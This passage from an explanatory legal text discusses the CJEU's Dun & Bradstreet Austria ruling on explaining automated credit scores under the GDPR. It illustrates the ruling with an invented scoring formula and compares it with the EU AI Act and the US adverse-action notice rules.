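A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), using an automated credit assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Like Loomis, she had no proper account of how a company had calculated her score. But she could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which entitles people to information about automated decisions that affect them.

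The woman, known in the case as CK, spent more than five years trying to find out what that entitlement covers. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had also ruled on the dispute between SAS Institute and WPL. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled on what a company has to explain to the person it has scored.

### From a phone contract to Luxembourg

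Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her any more than it already had because of a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally.

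In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had not explained enough for CK to understand how it had predicted her behaviour, or at least had not properly justified its refusal to say more. The decision was final but left open exactly what D&B had to hand over. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that D&B had already met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

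CK challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. According to the expert, D&B had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, whether it treats a 25-year-old and a 29-year-old alike).

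The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the other information D&B gave her. If the formula she received did not reproduce other people's scores, D&B must have used a different one.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the information D&B had given CK made her look like a very good credit risk, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the court referred several questions to the CJEU.

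### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU put CK's case on hold while it decided another, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. That case concerned an obvious defence for a credit agency, that it only supplies a number and the bank or phone company makes the decision. The bank may then reply that it knows only the number, and if both are right, nobody has to explain the calculation.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) removed most of this difficulty. The court held, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. If a phone company routinely turns away everyone below a certain score, the agency that produces the score has made a decision and must provide the explanation.

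According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the SCHUFA ruling did not determine how much an agency has to explain. For this reason, the Vienna court said yes when the CJEU asked whether it still wanted answers.

### What the court required

The CJEU began by comparing how the GDPR's translations express the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. In English and German, the word can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and of some value.

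The court treated "logic" in the same way. The Czech version refers to a procedure and the Polish to principles, and the court used both. It held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the result. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough, because it would not describe what D&B did with CK's data.

The court decided how much detail this requires by considering what the explanation is for. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on an automated decision, to contest it and to have a human intervene. They can't use these rights well without understanding the reasons for the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation, but a recital does, recitals being the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's purposes. The court relied on that recital in concluding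 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The court held that a company does not meet this requirement merely by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail. The Vienna court's expert had listed the formula as a minimum disclosure. A company may still include it, but it also has to provide something more useful. The court also held that a system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it.

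The judgment suggests one form the explanation could take. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. (This is a contrastive explanation, in Miller's terms.)

### One refusal and three letters

Suppose a woman of 30 applies for a phone contract. She has lived at her address for 8 months and has one late payment on record. A credit agency estimates the probability that she will pay her bills with this invented formula:

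z = 0.5 + 0.02 × age + 0.03 × months at address − 1.2 × late payments

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Her z is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.24 − 1.2 = 0.14, which gives a probability of 53%. The phone company refuses anyone below 70%. She asks the agency for an explanation, and it can answer in several ways.

The company could send her the formula. With her data and the 70% threshold, she could then use a calculator to work out why she failed, provided she knew how to use the constant e. Many people don't, so the formula alone would probably fail the court's test. The word "complex" in the judgment leaves room for simpler cases. The four-line rule list that Angelino, Rudin and colleagues produced from the Florida data is also an algorithm, but anyone can read it. A company that used such a list might well satisfy the court by sending it to customers along with their data.

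The agency could instead write that it had considered her age, the time she had lived at her address and her payment record. She would then know which data to check. But she wouldn't know whether the late payment had caused her rejection or hardly mattered, or even whether a recent move counts for or against an applicant. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. A list of factors shows only which data it used. D&B's remark about equal weighting gave slightly more information than a list, but the Federal Administrative Court still found it inadequate.

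A third letter could tell her which changes would have altered the result:

| Change in her data | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | refused |
| No late payment | 79% | accepted |
| 32 months at her address instead of 8 | 70% | accepted |
| Aged 66 instead of 30 | 70% | accepted |

She can act on this information. If the late payment belongs to another person with the same name, she can have the record corrected and contest the refusal. If it is hers but the bank caused it, she can explain this to an employee. If all the data are correct, she at least knows that staying where she is for two more years would help if nothing else changes.

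The third letter comes closest to what the court described, but the agency would need to be careful about leaving out rows. If the letter mentioned only the late payment, it would be true, but she would not learn that the agency also uses her age. She can't change her age to 66, but she may want to argue that a phone company shouldn't judge her by age at all. The judgment requires that she be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so the safest letter would combine the list of factors with the changes. The court said only that the Vienna court "could" accept this kind of explanation, which leaves national courts free to ask for more in other cases.

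### Open enough to contest

Most of the agency's method stays hidden even after the third letter. If the agency used no formula and accepted anyone with no late payments or at least 32 months at the same address, the rows about the late payment and the address would still read "accepted". But a 20-year-old with one late payment and 32 months at her address would get 66% from the formula and be refused, while the simple rule would accept her. An applicant who learns only about those two changes can't tell which method the agency uses, though she doesn't need to know this to dispute a late payment that isn't hers.

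In this distinct legal sense, a black box is open to a person with the right to contest a decision when the reasons she is given are good enough for her to contest it. The weights may remain secret, and perhaps nobody fully understands them. By the same standard, a company could disclose its entire formula without opening the box to most of its customers, because they could not use the formula to contest a decision.

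In the CJEU's judgment, "black box" appears only in the Vienna court's questions, where it has yet another meaning.

### A box that only a court may open

The Vienna court used "black box" to mean an arrangement in which a company discloses protected information to an authority or a court, but not to the person who asked for it, in this case CK. The court had in mind trade secrets and other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

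The CJEU adopted a more flexible version. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. According to the GDPR's recitals, concern for trade secrets should not be a reason to withhold everything.

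Austrian law had gone further in protecting companies by denying people, as a rule, access to their data whenever access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because courts have to weigh access against secrecy case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

Under this procedure, a company can no longer decide for itself that its secret matters more than the customer's rights. A court can also check whether the information is a trade secret, which under EU law means that it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This is an improvement on *Loomis*, in which the judges knew no more about the formula than the defendant did.

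It is less clear how well the procedure will work for complicated systems. A judge who received a neural network's weights would need an expert to interpret them, and CK would have to trust both the judge and the expert about evidence she couldn't see.

### When the reasons don't match

A company could give a customer false reasons, even if they are short, clear and useful for contesting the decision. CK's case suggests this is a practical worry, since the information D&B gave CK pointed to a good credit rating but the operator received a bad one. The Vienna court feared that the right to an explanation would be worthless if people could not check the explanation, because any company could supply incorrect information.

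The CJEU considered two possible reasons for the mismatch. D&B might have failed to give CK the profile it had prepared for the phone operator, in which case she can demand it because it is personal data about her. Or D&B might have reached two different results, one with equal weighting and one without. It would then have to explain the difference and how it had obtained the result that counted against her.

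The words "actually applied" rule out false explanations, but they don't give CK an easy way to detect one. She could easily tell something was wrong because a very good score doesn't fit with a refusal. If D&B had sent her a poor score and a plausible but invented reason, she might never have suspected anything.

The risk depends on the kind of reason the company gives. "We would have accepted you without the late payment" is a statement about inputs and outputs. The agency or a court-appointed expert can check it by running the system again without the late payment, so even a company that uses a neural network can give honest reasons of this type.

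An explanation such as "Your late payment was the main reason" is harder to verify. A company may have taken it from a simpler model that imitates the network, and that model may give a different result for this applicant, or the same result based on different factors.

True reasons can mislead as well. Suppose that the invented agency really uses

z = 1.3 + 0.02 × age + 0.03 × months at address − 1.2 × late payments − 0.8 × district,

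where "district" is 1 for people in the applicant's part of town and 0 for everyone else. Her z is still 0.14, and the agency would still have accepted her without the late payment. But it would also have accepted her with the late payment, at 72%, if she had lived across the river. An agency that tells her only about the late payment is telling the truth while concealing the fact she would probably most want to contest.

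The judgment doesn't permit this omission, because she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. But again, she is unlikely to discover the omission on her own. A data protection authority has a better chance, since the GDPR lets it obtain from a company all the information it needs for its work. A court could also compare the scores of people with similar records in different parts of town. That is a strong argument for having the company produce the expert's list of scores, even if only the court sees it.

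### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two provisions about explanation for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

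The provisions are meant to work together. According to *EU AI Act Article 86* on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the provider's instructions under Article 13 give the deployer the information it needs to write an explanation, and the provider doesn't have to answer requests from affected people.

Articles 13 and 86 apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 13 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to systems in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a chapter that the postponement doesn't cover. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without a special date apply from 2 August 2026,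 and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

Article 86 already gives people a right to ask for an explanation, but they may have to wait to use it, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect generally come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A credit agency that keeps its present system unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years.

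Even after that, someone in CK's position will probably rely mainly on the GDPR. It covers automated decisions whatever technology produced them, while a fixed formula with weights chosen by hand may not count as an AI system. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Requests under it go to the deployer, but if an agency runs the system and a phone company only receives the score, it isn't obvious that the phone company is "using" the system. The SCHUFA ruling deals with this problem under the GDPR by treating the agency's score as a decision.

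### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

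This duty is wider than the European one in that it also applies when a loan officer makes the decision without a computer, but it requires less explanation. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of saying that the residence was too short. If the woman with the late payment had applied for an American loan, a notice listing her payment record and length of residence could have been enough, but it would probably not meet the standard in the CJEU's judgment.

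In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB concluded that lenders still have to comply with the notice requirement if they use artificial intelligence or machine learning in any part of a decision.

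The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It also withdrew a later circular about lenders' use of sample forms for these notices. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026.

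Even after the circular's withdrawal, the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for lenders that can't understand their own models. But applicants have lost a plain statement from the regulator that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving those reasons. In Europe, the CJEU had said much the same less than three months before the withdrawal, in a judgment that national courts must follow.
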